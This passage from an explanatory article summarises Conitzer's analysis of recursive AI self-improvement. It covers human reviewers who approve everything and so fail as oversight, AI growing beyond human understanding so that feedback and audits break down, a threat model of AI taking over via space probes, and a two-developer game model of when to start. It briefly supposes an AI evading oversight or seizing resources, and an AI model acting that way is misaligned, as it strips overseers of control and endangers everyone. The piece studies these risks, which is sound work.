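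In the earlier illustration, reviewers who approve everything leave all five bad updates in place, however many updates they review. The number of changes people approve is therefore weak evidence of safety. Developers could test their reviewers as they would test a monitor, by slipping in changes they know to be bad.

Conitzer also thinks the process may become too fast or too complex for people to follow. He describes three ways that successful recursive self-improvement might turn out:

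- AI becomes much better at what it does now, such as proving theorems and breaking into computers, but stays mostly digital.
- AI acts independently in the physical world, for example by running robot factories, but still reasons in terms that people understand.
- AI thinks in concepts that people can't grasp.

In the third case, he says, asking people for feedback might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog has preferences, but it can't understand the choice. Guaranteed Safe AI would have the same problem, because people would have to write or audit a world model and a specification in terms they understand, and the model and specification might leave out the important parts of what the AI was doing.

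Conitzer thinks that if people fully automate alignment research, building the automated researcher will be the last alignment work they do, so they have to get it right. He thinks automating the research would be better than nothing if companies went ahead anyway, but he would not rely on it.

### Not starting

At an October 2026 event organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer's working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. The conditions ranged from fixing computer vulnerabilities to making sure the resulting AI didn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He suspects the members disagreed because they had different outcomes in mind. He wants people to be able to think clearly about those outcomes before anyone proceeds.

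One developer's restraint may achieve little if another goes ahead, so Conitzer models the decision as a game between two players, A and B. A player who starts the process gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage *r* to both players. The table shows the result for A.

| Assumption | Both start | Only A starts | Only B starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage adds up, *r* = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
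| Damage adds up, *r* = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| Damage adds up, *r* = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| Damage is the same if one or both start, *r* = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When *r* is 1/4, both players start and are better off for it. When *r* is 3/4, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by starting, but both end up worse off than if neither had started. When *r* is 3/2 and the damage adds up, starting is a mistake whatever the other player does.

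The last row might apply if recursive self-improvement is either always catastrophic or always safe, so that a second attempt adds no danger. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't. But if one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too, since a flammable house will burn down either way.

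In that case, A's decision depends on how likely B is to start. If A thinks the probability is *q*, holding back gives A an expected result of −3*q*/2 and starting gives −1/2, so A does better by holding back when *q* is below one in three. Each side needs less trust in the other when the shared danger is greater. If *r* were 10, A would do better by holding back unless B was more than 90% likely to start.

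Guarantees could be useful here even if nobody could prove that a self-improving system was safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that countries could agree on some nuclear treaties partly because each could verify what the others were doing, and they hope that proofs about AI systems could help in a similar way. Dickson's objection still applies, since an inspector would have to confirm that a proof described the system a company was running. But inspections could be imperfect in the flammable-house case. With *r* at 3/2, they would only have to convince each side that the other had less than a one-third chance of starting.

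This works only if both players think the danger is large. A company that puts *r* at 1/4 will start no matter what its rivals do, and inspections won't change that decision. In Conitzer's model both players know *r*, but he doesn't think anyone understands the risks well enough to estimate it.
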